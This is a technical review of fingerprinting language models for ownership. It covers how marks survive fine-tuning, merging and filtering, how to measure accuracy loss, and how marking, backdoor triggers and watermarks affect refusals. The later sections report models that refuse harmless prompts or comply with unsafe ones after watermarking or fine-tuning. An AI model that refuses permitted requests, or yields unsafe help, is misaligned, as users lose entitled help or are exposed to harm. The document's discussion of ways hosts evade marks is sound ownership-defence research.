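Requiring 24 matches out of 32 would miss almost a third of these copies. The simplest reason to embed more than a handful of keys is that doubling their number reduces both errors. With more keys, the share that match varies less by chance, so the owner can accept a smaller share.

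Besides fine-tuning, someone can wear down a mark by merging the stolen model with another, which means averaging their weights. Nasery and colleagues merged a Llama-3.1-8B that carried 1,024 fingerprints with Meta's own instruction-tuned version. When the marked model contributed 90 percent of the average, 95 percent of the fingerprints survived. When the two models contributed equally, 61 percent survived, and the 41-out-of-64 rule would miss more than half of such copies. Testing 256 keys and requiring 124 matches would catch nearly all of these copies and keep the false-positive limit below 1.5 in 100,000.

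Adding more keys can't establish ownership of every copy. When the marked model contributed only a fifth of the merge, 11 percent of the fingerprints survived. That is below the one in three that might match by chance in the worst case, so under that assumption, no number of keys with three candidates each could support a claim. The owner would need more candidates per key or good evidence that chance matches are rarer.

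A host can also hide fingerprints without changing the weights. With 1,024 fingerprints in the model, adding an instruction around each query cut their success rate from 99 to 55 percent. Including system prompts in the fingerprint training raised it back to 98.5 percent. This remedy may make the model follow system prompts unreliably, a problem Russinovich and colleagues noticed when they turned on a similar option. In their tests of Chain & Hash, rewording the model's output with GPT-4o left two of the ten fingerprints working, the minimum their rule requires to identify a copy.

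### Why an owner may want thousands of keys

An owner may have to reveal a key to prove a claim, and once other hosts know it, they can filter it out. Nasery and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that every key becomes useless after one test. If each test uses 64 keys, a model with 1,024 fingerprints allows 16 tests, and one with 24,576 allows 384. In Chain & Hash, a claimant has to present the questions, the response list and the hash function, which exposes all ten questions at the first public dispute.

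Tracing a leak to one host also takes more keys, especially if hosts cooperate and suppress any answer on which their copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues counter such collusion by giving each key to each copy at random, with probability p. Some keys then end up in all the colluders' copies. Those copies agree on the response, so comparing them reveals nothing. The owner counts how many of each copy's keys work on the suspect service and accuses the host with the highest count. Their proof shows that the method works if

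M · pᴷ ≥ 4K · ln(2N/δ), with p = 1/(2K)

M is now the total number of keys in the pool, N is the number of copies, and K is the number of colluding hosts, which is at least two. δ is the accepted probability that an innocent host scores as high as the highest-scoring colluder. The left side is the average number of keys that all K colluders share.

With 100 copies and δ at 1 percent, protecting against two colluders requires a pool of about 1,300 keys, with some 320 in each copy. Three colluders raise the pool to about 25,700 keys, with 4,300 in each copy. Four raise it to 649,000, with about 81,000 in each copy, far more than anyone in this literature has embedded in one model. The proof shows that these numbers are sufficient, so fewer keys may work in practice, but the requirement rises steeply as the group grows.

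Russinovich and colleagues propose a less demanding arrangement in which every pair of copies shares at least two keys. N copies then need at least N(N − 1) keys, or 9,900 for 100 copies, and each copy carries 198. But if each key belongs to only one pair, three hosts can escape detection by rejecting every answer on which their copies disagree, because no key is common to all three.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, avoid fixed keys. They argue that memorised responses are easy to filter and often fail to survive fine-tuning or quantisation. (Chain & Hash did better on quantisation, losing at most 2.5 percent of its fingerprint strength when the weights were stored as 8-bit integers.) Gloaguen and colleagues train the model to watermark its answers to prompts from one broad domain, such as French text. The owner can then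 test with any French prompt instead of using up a limited list of keys. But ordinary French speakers also receive marked answers, so whoever approves such a model should test its French separately.

For most owners, hundreds of fingerprints in each copy should be enough. For example, ten checks with 64 fresh keys each would use 640 fingerprints. Owners need thousands if they expect many public disputes or collusion among three or more hosts.

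### Making each fingerprint cheaper

Random responses damage the model, but a response that is too natural doesn't prove ownership, because unrelated models would give it too. Nasery and colleagues developed perinucleus sampling to find responses between these extremes.

Suppose the key is "In the morning the baker opened the", and the unmarked model assigns these invented probabilities to the next word:

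| Next word | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| shop | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| door | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| oven | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| window | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| bakery | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| shutters | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| bag | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| gate | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The method has two settings, a threshold t and a width k. With t at 0.8, the owner goes down the list until the running total reaches at least 0.8. The first three words, "shop", "door" and "oven", reach that total and form the nucleus. With k at 3, the next three words, "window", "bakery" and "shutters", become the candidates, and the owner picks one of them at random. If the owner picks "shutters", its training loss starts at −ln 0.03, or about 3.5. The loss for a random word with a probability of one in ten million would start at about 16.

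The nucleus always contains the most probable token, so the unmarked model never gives the fingerprint response when it always outputs the most probable token. For a longer response, the owner picks only the first token in this way and lets the model generate the rest.

A lower threshold makes the responses more natural and harms the model less, but it also makes an unrelated model more likely to give the same response by chance. With t at 0.4, the nucleus in the example contains only "shop", so "door" becomes a candidate, even though many unrelated models might produce it. A higher threshold selects less likely words. In models with 1,024 fingerprints and a width of 3, the average benchmark score stayed fairly flat up to a threshold of 0.9 and then dropped sharply. Nasery and colleagues chose 0.8, which keeps the probability of every response in the unmarked model below 0.2, and the average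 probability was 0.014.

The width affects the strength of the mark more directly, because it is the k in the false-positive formula. With the threshold at 0.8, benchmark scores stayed flat up to a width of 10 and fell beyond it, though Nasery and colleagues consider the loss small below 100. Their main experiments use a width of 3. Raising it to 10 would reduce the number of matches needed from 24 to 17 out of 32, without weakening the false-positive limit or visibly reducing accuracy. The mark might survive fine-tuning less well, however, because the responses become less probable, and fully random ones survive it badly.

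The choice of keys also affects the damage. When the responses were random, keys made of random words did the least harm, apparently because they are so unlike ordinary text that memorising them barely affects useful behaviour. Natural English keys did more harm, but less than keys somewhere between English and random words. Since hosts can filter out random strings, Nasery and colleagues chose English keys and limited the damage through their choice of responses.

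### From 16 to 24,576 fingerprints

Their main experiment marked Llama-3.1-8B with between 16 and 24,576 fingerprints. An instruction-tuned version of the model generated each key as a sentence starting with a given common English word. The keys were 16 tokens long and the responses one token. Training stopped after 40 passes, or earlier if the average loss fell below 0.005, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.5 percent for the expected response. Each experiment ran three times with new fingerprints.

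With random responses to English keys, the average score on the six benchmarks began to fall noticeably beyond 256 fingerprints. With Perinucleus responses, it stayed close to the unmarked model's score up to 24,576 fingerprints. The exact gap is hard to determine because Nasery and colleagues show the unmarked score only as a line in their charts, without printing its value. They claim in the abstract that the fingerprints do not degrade the model's utility, but mention a low loss in the main chart's caption. An owner with a fixed acceptance margin will have to measure the difference.

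Results on other models suggest that the loss is sometimes large enough to matter. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B lost up to about 5 percent of their original scores with up to 8,192 fingerprints embedded. At that rate, a model that scores 60 would lose up to 3 points, more than many developers would accept for an ownership mark.

The results may also look slightly better than they should, because Nasery and colleagues chose the training settings based on scores on tinyBenchmarks, a set of shortened benchmarks. They did not tune the settings for persistence. An owner who uses the same settings on a different model may lose more accuracy.

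### Trading persistence for accuracy

All the models in the main comparison, including those with random responses, had two protections against damage, model averaging and data mixing.

Model averaging pulls the weights back towards the original after every training step:

new weights = (1 − λ) · trained weights + λ · original weights

Nasery and colleagues set λ to 0.75, so each averaging step combines 75% of the original weight with 25% of the updated one. If a weight starts at 1.00 and a training step moves it to 1.08, averaging brings it back to 1.02. Another step of the same size takes it to 1.10, and averaging returns it to 1.025. If such steps continue, the weight after averaging never exceeds about 1.027. The effect is the same as a penalty on the squared distance from the original weights. Among the settings tested with 1,024 fingerprints, a high λ was important for keeping benchmark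 scores up.

Data mixing means including text that the original model generated in the training data. This text made up a quarter of the data in the Llama-3.1-8B experiments. It serves the same purpose as the original model's replies in Chain & Hash.

Nasery and colleagues then embedded 1,024 fingerprints with and without these two protections. All the keys were in English. The last column gives persistence after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

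| Responses | Averaging and mixing | Average benchmark score | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Without the protections, switching from random to Perinucleus responses raised the benchmark score by 14.5 points and more than doubled persistence. If the unmarked model scored at least as well as the best marked one, random responses without the protections lowered its score by at least 17.6 points.

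The protections raised the benchmark score but left fewer fingerprints working after fine-tuning. The random version gained 12.3 points, but only 91 of its 1,024 fingerprints survived. The Perinucleus version gained 3.1 points, and its surviving fingerprints fell from about 994 to 788. A likely reason is that weights held close to the original contain a smaller change, which further training can undo more easily. The experiment used both protections together, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

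The owner can make up for lost persistence by testing more keys. At 97 percent persistence, the rule of 24 out of 32 catches practically every fine-tuned copy. At 77 percent it catches 69 percent, and the rule of 41 out of 64 raises this to 99 percent. The owner therefore keeps 3.1 points of accuracy by testing 32 more keys each time. With 1,024 keys available, this is worthwhile for an owner who expects few disputes, but less so for one who expects many disputes or heavy fine-tuning by hosts. Persistence fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of Alpaca examples, so each tenfold increase in the data removed a similar share of the fingerprints. Fine-tuning on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, removed fewer than Alpaca did, perhaps because its prompts resemble the keys less.

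After marking, the owner can also measure the probability of each key's response and save the keys with the most probable responses for the cases that matter most. Fine-tuning tended to erase fingerprints whose responses already had a lower probability in the marked model. The probability of the key or response before marking did little to predict which fingerprints would be erased.

Nasery and colleagues also tried two ways of using more computation to reduce the trade-off. The first, meta-learning, simulates fine-tuning on unrelated data while embedding the mark, and adjusts the weights so that the fingerprints survive it. With 1,024 Perinucleus fingerprints and no other protection, this raised persistence from 97.1 to 99.3 percent and the benchmark score from 58.0 to 58.7. The second adds new weights to the model and trains only those weights on the fingerprints. Adding 0.1 percent more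 parameters improved accuracy on tinyBenchmarks. But because the original weights don't change, anyone who identified the added ones could delete them and recover the unmarked model.

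## Measuring the loss of accuracy

Xu and colleagues require a harmless mark to leave only a "statistically negligible" gap in performance, but their survey doesn't specify a statistical test or how small a gap must be to count as negligible. A non-significant result on a standard significance test would mean only that chance alone could easily have produced the gap. It would not prove that there is no loss, and such a result is easier to get when the owner tests the model on fewer questions.

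HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates that two typical models must differ by about 8 points on it for the difference to be statistically significant, even if the analyst compares their answers question by question. A marked model and its original agree on most questions, so a smaller difference between them would be significant, but the test could still miss a real loss of two or three points.

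*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) applies a stricter rule to changes that make models cheaper to run. The tester first states the smallest loss that matters and then checks whether the data exclude it. Kaplan set this bound at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale, and called two models equivalent only if the 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lay entirely within ±0.3. (The interval is 90 percent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5 percent error rate.) For an ownership mark, the bound is the acceptance margin, which the owner sets in advance, and a loss is "negligible" if it is smaller than that margin.

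### Choosing the control models

The unmarked original shows how the model has changed for customers. If the training data included ordinary samples, the owner also needs a control model trained on those samples alone, because the total change has two parts:

marked − original = (marked − control) + (control − original)

Suppose the original model scores 60.0, a control trained the same way but without fingerprints scores 61.5, and the marked model scores 61.0. Customers get a model that is one point better than the original, but the fingerprints lowered its score by half a point. The rising averages in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* could hide a loss of this kind, because the paper had no such control.

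The control should get the same ordinary samples, learning rate and number of training steps as the marked model. The number of steps is easy to get wrong. Chain & Hash, for example, trains until the model has learned every fingerprint, which a control without fingerprints would never do. The owner should mark the model first, record the number of steps, and train the control for the same number.

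The owner should also run the original model twice to measure how much its answers vary without a mark. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,282 questions, then repeated the test with the same command. On 1.3 percent of the questions, the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changing the serving software, the hardware or the number of processors raised this to between 2.4 and 2.8 percent. The answers vary because of rounding. Processors work with low-precision numbers, and the order in which they add them affects the result.

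The marked and unmarked models should run on the same software and hardware. In a study by Kübler and colleagues, a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 39 points below the original. They suspect a bug in the serving software, because the drop was much smaller when they checked the model in another program. If an owner ran only the marked model on software with such a bug, the drop would look like damage from the mark.

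### Choosing tasks and settings

Damage can vary widely between tasks, so the tests should resemble the work that customers will give the model. Most of the detailed evidence comes from compression, which, like marking, alters a model that is supposed to stay the same. When Kaplan reduced the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to 3 bits, the model lost 0.09 points on simple arithmetic, 0.46 on English prose, 0.91 on Chinese prose and 1.11 on hard mathematics and programming. The original had top ratings on every arithmetic problem, so that test was too easy to reveal much. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial models, found that every compression method did more damage on questions about numbers than on classification. An owner whose customers will use the model for calculations should therefore not rely on a test of commonsense reasoning.

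Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, takes little compute but is an unreliable substitute for testing answers. One of Kaplan's altered models produced repetitive nonsense with a perplexity of 1.151, better than the 1.239 for the original model's response, because repetition is easy to predict.

Long answers need a different test, so Kaplan had another language model rate each response. Kaplan first checked the ratings by comparing two sets of responses from the unmodified model, where the true difference is zero. With 220 prompts, the 95 percent interval for the average difference was about ±0.11 points. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts.

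Before testing, the owner should fix the system prompt, the number of worked examples, the maximum length, the temperature and the rule for extracting answers, and use the same settings for every model. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and testers often set it to zero to reduce noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless customers will also use the model at zero.

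In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At the normal temperature, the variance of a single score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between questions and 1/6 from randomness in the answers. At temperature zero, the randomness disappears, but the model is now certain to get each question either right or wrong, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total variance is therefore the same, but the tester has changed the model's behaviour.

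Asking each question several times and averaging the scores is a better way to reduce noise. In the same example, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. Repetition cannot reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the differences between questions remain.

### When gains cancel losses

A marked model can score the same as its original and still give wrong answers to questions that the original got right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied this effect in compressed models. They call an answer a flip if it changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Six compression schemes changed accuracy by at most 2 percent on seven benchmarks, yet up to 13.6 percent of the answers flipped. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the number of flips on multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40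 percent.

An altered model gains almost as many right answers as it loses because its wrong answers change more often. When Llama 2 70B answered MMLU questions correctly, the probability of its first choice exceeded that of its second by an average of 0.76, compared with only 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to reverse the order when the gap is narrow. For example, one form of 4-bit compression changed 5.0 percent of the model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right, and usually a better chance, because the model doesn't assign the remaining options equal probability.

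*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for small random disturbances:

share of first choices that change ≈ ρ · σ / √π

Here σ is the standard deviation of the disturbance to each token's score, and ρ measures how often the two highest scores are nearly tied. Doubling σ roughly doubles the number of changes. But fingerprint training pushes the model towards particular responses instead of disturbing scores at random, so an owner can't assume that gains and losses will balance as neatly as they often do under compression.

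Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even when accuracy stays the same. In a test of 80 two-turn conversations, compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than their originals. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur in models that are no worse than their originals. One compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flipped 8.7 percent of the answers with no measurable loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0 percent and lost 0.79 points. The number of flips therefore measures how much two models differ, but measuring how much worse one of them is requires subtracting the correct answers gained from those lost.

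Both numbers are useful to someone approving a marked model, especially if customers have built products around particular answers. The flips need a baseline, however. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and software changes. The owner can get this baseline from the second run of the original model.

### An interval for a net loss of 0.4 points

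Suppose an owner asks the original and the marked model the same 10,000 questions, with these invented results:

| | Marked model right | Marked model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 6,700 | 300 |
| Original wrong | 260 | 2,740 |

The original scores 70.0 percent and the marked model 69.6 percent, a net loss of 0.4 points. To calculate the uncertainty, give each question a value D. D is 1 if the marked model lost the answer, −1 if it gained it, and 0 if both models were right or both were wrong. The average of D is the net loss:

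(300 − 260) / 10,000 = 0.004

The variance of D is the average of D² minus the square of the average of D. Since D² is 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, its average is the share of answers that flipped, 0.030 + 0.026 = 0.056. The variance is then

0.056 − 0.004² = 0.055984

The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between random samples of 10,000 questions, is √(0.055984 / 10,000), or 0.00237. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

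0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.237 = 0.40 ± 0.46 percentage points

The interval runs from a gain of 0.06 points to a loss of 0.86.

This is a paired interval, because it compares the two models on each question. If the owner had only the two totals and treated them as independent, the standard error would be

√((0.700 × 0.300 + 0.696 × 0.304) / 10,000) = 0.0065

and the interval would run from a gain of 0.87 points to a loss of 1.67. The paired interval is narrower because the 9,440 questions on which the models agree add almost nothing to the uncertainty about their difference.

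The paired interval makes a loss of 1 point on questions of this kind implausible, but it does not rule out a loss of 0.8 or no loss at all. Kaplan's rule uses the 90 percent interval, which runs from 0.01 to 0.79, so the model would pass with an acceptance margin of 1 point and fail with a margin of 0.5.

A significance test is a poor guide for the owner here because the result depends on which version of the test is used. The 95 percent interval includes zero, so the usual two-sided test finds no significant difference. Kübler and colleagues prefer a one-sided test, which looks only for losses. It calculates the probability that a fair coin would come up heads at least 300 times in 560 tosses, with one toss for each flipped answer. That probability is just under 5 percent, so the one-sided test finds a significant loss in the same data. An owner who chose the test after seeing the data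 could report either result.

The width of the interval also depends on the number of questions. With the same shares of flips, the interval would run from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 1.9 for 1,000 questions, and from a loss of 0.17 points to a loss of 0.63 for 40,000. When there are very few flips, the simple formula becomes unreliable, and Newcombe's interval for paired proportions is a better choice. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses Newcombe's interval to compare robot controllers.

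The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP. If the same factor applied to the example, the interval would run from a gain of 1.0 point to a loss of 1.8. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

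Even a correct interval describes only the average change across the test. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 questions are about medicine, and on those the marked model loses 120 correct answers and gains 20. Its accuracy in medicine falls by 10 percentage points. On the other 9,000 questions it loses 180 correct answers and gains 240, an improvement of 0.7 points, so the overall loss is still 0.4 points. A hospital would want to know about the loss in medicine. The owner should therefore calculate an interval for each important subject as well as for the whole test.

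### Several tasks and several markings

Testing each task separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If an owner runs 24 independent tests at the 5 percent level on a model that has lost no accuracy, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5 percent divided by the number of tests and relaxes the threshold step by step for the others. The correction makes false alarms rarer but real losses harder to detect, so the owner should keep the list of tasks short and fix it in advance.

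Kübler and colleagues combine results across tasks in three ways. The pooled test puts all the questions together and works best when the damage is widespread. The max-drop test checks whether the largest drop is bigger than chance would produce among so many tasks, which suits damage to a single skill. Fisher's method combines the separate p-values and suits cases in between. They flag a model if any test does, and report that this can detect a loss as small as 0.3 points.

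That claim needs some caution because using three tests can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15 percent. If the owner corrected for this by dividing the 5 percent threshold by three, the 0.3-point loss would not be significant in any of the tests, since its p-values were 2.5, 4.6 and 7.6 percent and the new threshold would be about 1.7 percent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to three or more models, so an owner with two control models can use it.

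The loss of accuracy can also vary between markings, because a new random seed can change the keys, the responses and the order of the training samples. An owner comparing methods should therefore repeat the marking, as Nasery and colleagues did, and record each result, because an average can hide a large loss. For example, losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.8 points average only 0.7.

The spread between seeds can't replace the paired interval. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, the variation due to the choice of questions. Models trained with different seeds answer the same questions, so comparing them doesn't measure data noise.

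The owner has to test the exact model that customers will get before deciding whether to release it. If the owner made several marked versions and picked the one with the best score, some of its advantage over the others is probably luck, so it needs another test with questions that were not used to choose it.

### Testing again after later changes

Hosts may quantise or fine-tune a model before customers use it, and the same treatment can affect two models very differently. Kaplan's 3-bit compression lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 1.8. A marked model is much closer to its original than these two are to each other, but the owner can't know without testing that a treatment will affect the marked model and the original in the same way.

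The fair comparison for a quantised marked model is a quantised original, because comparing it with the full-precision original would combine the accuracy lost to the mark with the accuracy lost to quantisation. If the marked model is 0.4 points less accurate than the original at full precision and 1.5 points less accurate when both are quantised, the mark has made the model more sensitive to quantisation.

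The owner should fine-tune the marked and unmarked models with the same settings and the same data, preferably data like the customers' own. Published experiments offer little guidance on this comparison. *Instructional Fingerprinting* measured accuracy right after marking, then fine-tuned the models mainly to test whether the fingerprints survived.

### What published results can establish

The harmlessness results for the methods described earlier compare total scores before and after marking, which is enough to detect severe damage. For example, *From Construction to Injection* found losses with LoRA that are too large to dismiss as rounding errors in the software.

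With 25,282 questions and about 9 percent of answers flipping, Kübler and colleagues could measure a change in accuracy only to within about 0.4 points either way. An average change of −0.02 for one editing method and −0.2 for another therefore does not show that the first is safer, particularly when the papers used different models and tasks. Readers also need the number of questions to tell whether Llama 2 7B's 10.6-point gain on WSC came from about ten answers in a hundred or a thousand in ten thousand.

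The evidence is stronger for the adapter version of the hedgehog mark, because the reported scores of three models did not change on any of the 24 tasks. Gains and losses could cancel exactly on one task but are very unlikely to do so on all 24, so the mark probably changed few answers. The result covers only those tasks, and only the models before any fine-tuning or quantisation.

Someone approving a marked model should ask for the marked and unmarked models' answers to each question, along with the settings used to produce them. These records are enough to count how many answers changed between right and wrong, and to calculate a paired confidence interval for the difference in accuracy. If the team that marked the model kept only the average scores, the approver has to run both models again.

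## Testing the safety behaviour of marked language models

No published study appears to have compared how often a language model refuses dangerous requests before and after its owner embedded a fingerprint. In the closest work, *MergePrint*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024) marked Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained to avoid harmful responses. That model would suit such a comparison, but their tests of whether the mark harmed the model mostly cover ordinary tasks. The test closest to safety uses ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic statements, and doesn't measure refusals.

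*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a network that turns a written description of a mark into the weight changes that embed it. Its results on harmlessness also concern ordinary performance. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* applied its gentler full fine-tuning to base models, which had no safety training to lose.

An ownership mark might affect a model's safety behaviour, because the same mechanism can be used to change refusals on purpose. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, train models to respond to secret triggers. One trigger makes the model name its owner, which is an ownership mark, and another makes it refuse harmful requests. They report that the models still do well on ordinary tasks.

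Research in two related areas shows that a model's refusals can change by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse less often, and output watermarks can make it refuse too little or too much.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on the instruction datasets Dolly and Alpaca. They used versions of both datasets without questions about safety, and cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly, 14,624 pairs. They trained each model for five passes over each dataset and repeated every run with five random seeds.

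The safety tests used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, from hate speech to unqualified medical advice. Another language model judged whether each reply gave substantial help with the request. The benchmark's developers had trained this judge on 2,640 human-labelled replies, and its agreement with human labels was 81 percent on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the tested model fulfilled.

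Fine-tuning raised this score substantially for both models on both datasets. Further passes over the data either raised it more or left it at the higher level. The score also varied with the random seed. After four passes over Dolly, Llama scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Repeated tests of the same fine-tuned model also gave different scores, which varied more than those from repeated tests of the original. One fine-tuned Llama twice received the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students. It rebuked the user once and wrote xenophobic remarks the other time.

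To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. This did far less damage than training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model was slightly safer after one pass but ended up slightly less safe than it started. The damage seems to come mainly from new content in the answers, and much less from fine-tuning itself.

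The study was limited to small models, one safety benchmark and English requests, and its experiment with self-written answers covered only Llama. The closed model GPT-4o-mini instead became safer on average after fine-tuning through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI's log showed a check against its usage policies, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that the company adds its own safeguards. An owner who marks a model with ordinary training software has no such safeguards unless they add them.

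### How much of this applies to fingerprints

Fingerprinting usually involves much less data. The hedgehog mark uses 60 training samples, including the ordinary ones, while Fraser and colleagues used 14,624 pairs. Five passes over 14,624 pairs amount to about 73,000 presentations. Larger marks can require far more training than the hedgehog mark. Nasery and colleagues allowed up to 40 passes, so 1,024 fingerprints could require about 41,000 presentations, and 24,576 fingerprints almost a million. Training often stops earlier, but an owner can't assume that every fingerprint requires little training.

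Even a small number of harmful training samples can do a lot of damage. According to Fraser and colleagues, Yang and colleagues removed the safeguards of chat models with 100 malicious examples. Fingerprint pairs are not malicious, but some responses may be riskier than others. Li and colleagues cite research which found that safety training is often shallow, affecting mainly the first few tokens of a reply. A model that learns to open with "Sure", one of the possible responses in Chain & Hash, could plausibly become more willing to comply with a harmful request than one that learns to open with an unrelated word such as "hedgehog". An owner can avoid this possible risk by choosing responses that don't express agreement.

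The ordinary samples may affect safety more than the fingerprints do. The hedgehog method takes its ordinary answers from public datasets, which resembles the training that weakened refusals in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues. Chain & Hash and the method of Nasery and colleagues use text from the original model instead, which is closer to the training on answers the model wrote itself, which did much less harm. The refusals of a chat model marked with the hedgehog method therefore need an especially close check.

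A penalty for drifting from the original model protects refusals only indirectly if its prompts include no dangerous requests. The owner could add such requests to the ordinary samples, with the original model's refusals as the answers. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) lists mixing in refusal examples among the known defences for fine-tuning, along with restricting the weight changes and repairing the model afterwards. It is hard to say which defence works best, because more than 60 percent of the 24 methods the paper reviewed had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. Whichever the owner chooses, the safety test must use requests that were not in the training data, because a model can memorise refusals.

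Another option is to mark the model before its final safety training. *SAME* (2026) tested whether such training would erase a mark that consists of the model's ability to understand a private vocabulary. The researchers trained the marked model on pairs of safer and less safe replies, using direct preference optimisation, and it could still use the private vocabulary afterwards. Fingerprints made of keys and responses might not survive as well, so an owner who tries this order has to measure the fingerprints' success rate again after the safety training.

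An owner who can't accept any risk that embedding a mark will weaken refusals could use an intrinsic fingerprint, which relies on features the model already has. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the pattern that refusals leave in its internal representations. The method relies on this pattern staying stable in modified copies, but a copy can keep the pattern and still refuse fewer requests than the original.

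### Output watermarks shift refusals in both directions

An output watermark changes how the model picks each token without changing its weights. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested two schemes on seven chat models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

The KGW scheme uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. A checker who knows the key can detect the watermark by counting green tokens, because watermarked text contains more of them than chance would produce.

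In the examples that Verma and colleagues print, δ is 2 and a quarter of the vocabulary is green. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by e², or about 7.4. Suppose a model would start its reply to a dangerous request with a refusing word 90 percent of the time and a complying word 10 percent of the time. If the refusing word is red and the complying word is green, the chance of the complying word becomes

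(0.10 × 7.4) / (0.10 × 7.4 + 0.90) = 0.45

The division into green and red ignores meaning, so it can just as easily favour the refusal.

The Gumbel scheme adds noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The key and the preceding tokens determine the noise. Averaged over all keys, each token keeps its original probability, so the scheme counts as distortion-free.

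Verma and colleagues tested the models on 3,819 prompts from five safety datasets and on 680 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They found two kinds of failure. In guard attenuation, the watermarked model becomes more helpful but less safe. In guard amplification, it refuses too many requests, including harmless ones.

Qwen2-7B became less cautious (attenuation). Its refusals of harmless prompts fell by 7.0 percent with KGW and 9.1 percent with Gumbel, while its unsafe replies rose by 1.2 and 3.9 percent, respectively. Phi-3-Mini became more cautious (amplification). It gave fewer unsafe replies, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose by 14.2 percent with KGW and 43.5 percent with Gumbel. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B became less safe, while their refusals of harmless prompts hardly changed.

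Marking also changed the safety behaviour of larger models. Qwen2.5-14B became overcautious with KGW, and Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe replies with both schemes. Truthfulness fell in most of the models, usually more with KGW, but Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B stayed close to their original scores.

The Gumbel results are surprising because the scheme preserves the average probabilities, but Verma and colleagues point out that it still restricts the randomness of each reply. This may matter at the start of the reply, because the tokens just before a chat model's reply are usually the same in every conversation, so a given key could favour the same opening words each time. If those words often determine whether the model refuses, the key could make the model refuse more or less often overall. Another key might have the opposite effect, so a test of a watermarked model should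 include several keys.

### Repair by choosing among several replies

Verma and colleagues repair the damage by generating several watermarked replies to each prompt. A reward model, which scores replies according to human preferences, then picks the best one. They call this alignment resampling. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, choosing the best of n replies raises the average score by at least

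σ · √(ln n) / √(π · ln 2)

The gain in score is 0.56σ for two replies and 0.80σ for four, so two replies are enough on average to offset a watermark that lowers the score by half a standard deviation.

In the experiments, choosing among two to four replies largely restored truthfulness, safety and willingness to answer harmless questions, and often raised them above their original level. Choosing the reply with the lowest perplexity did not work, because fluent text can still be unsafe. With a fixed key, the Gumbel scheme always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so it had to be modified. The modified version no longer preserves the original probabilities exactly. In an example with two tokens, a probability of 0.90 became about 0.82.

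In three models, choosing between two replies left the watermark detectable, changing the rate of missed watermarks by at most 1.5 percentage points. But some of the improvement in safety would probably occur without a watermark, because picking the best of four replies should help an unwatermarked model too. Measuring the remaining damage fairly would require giving both models the same number of attempts.

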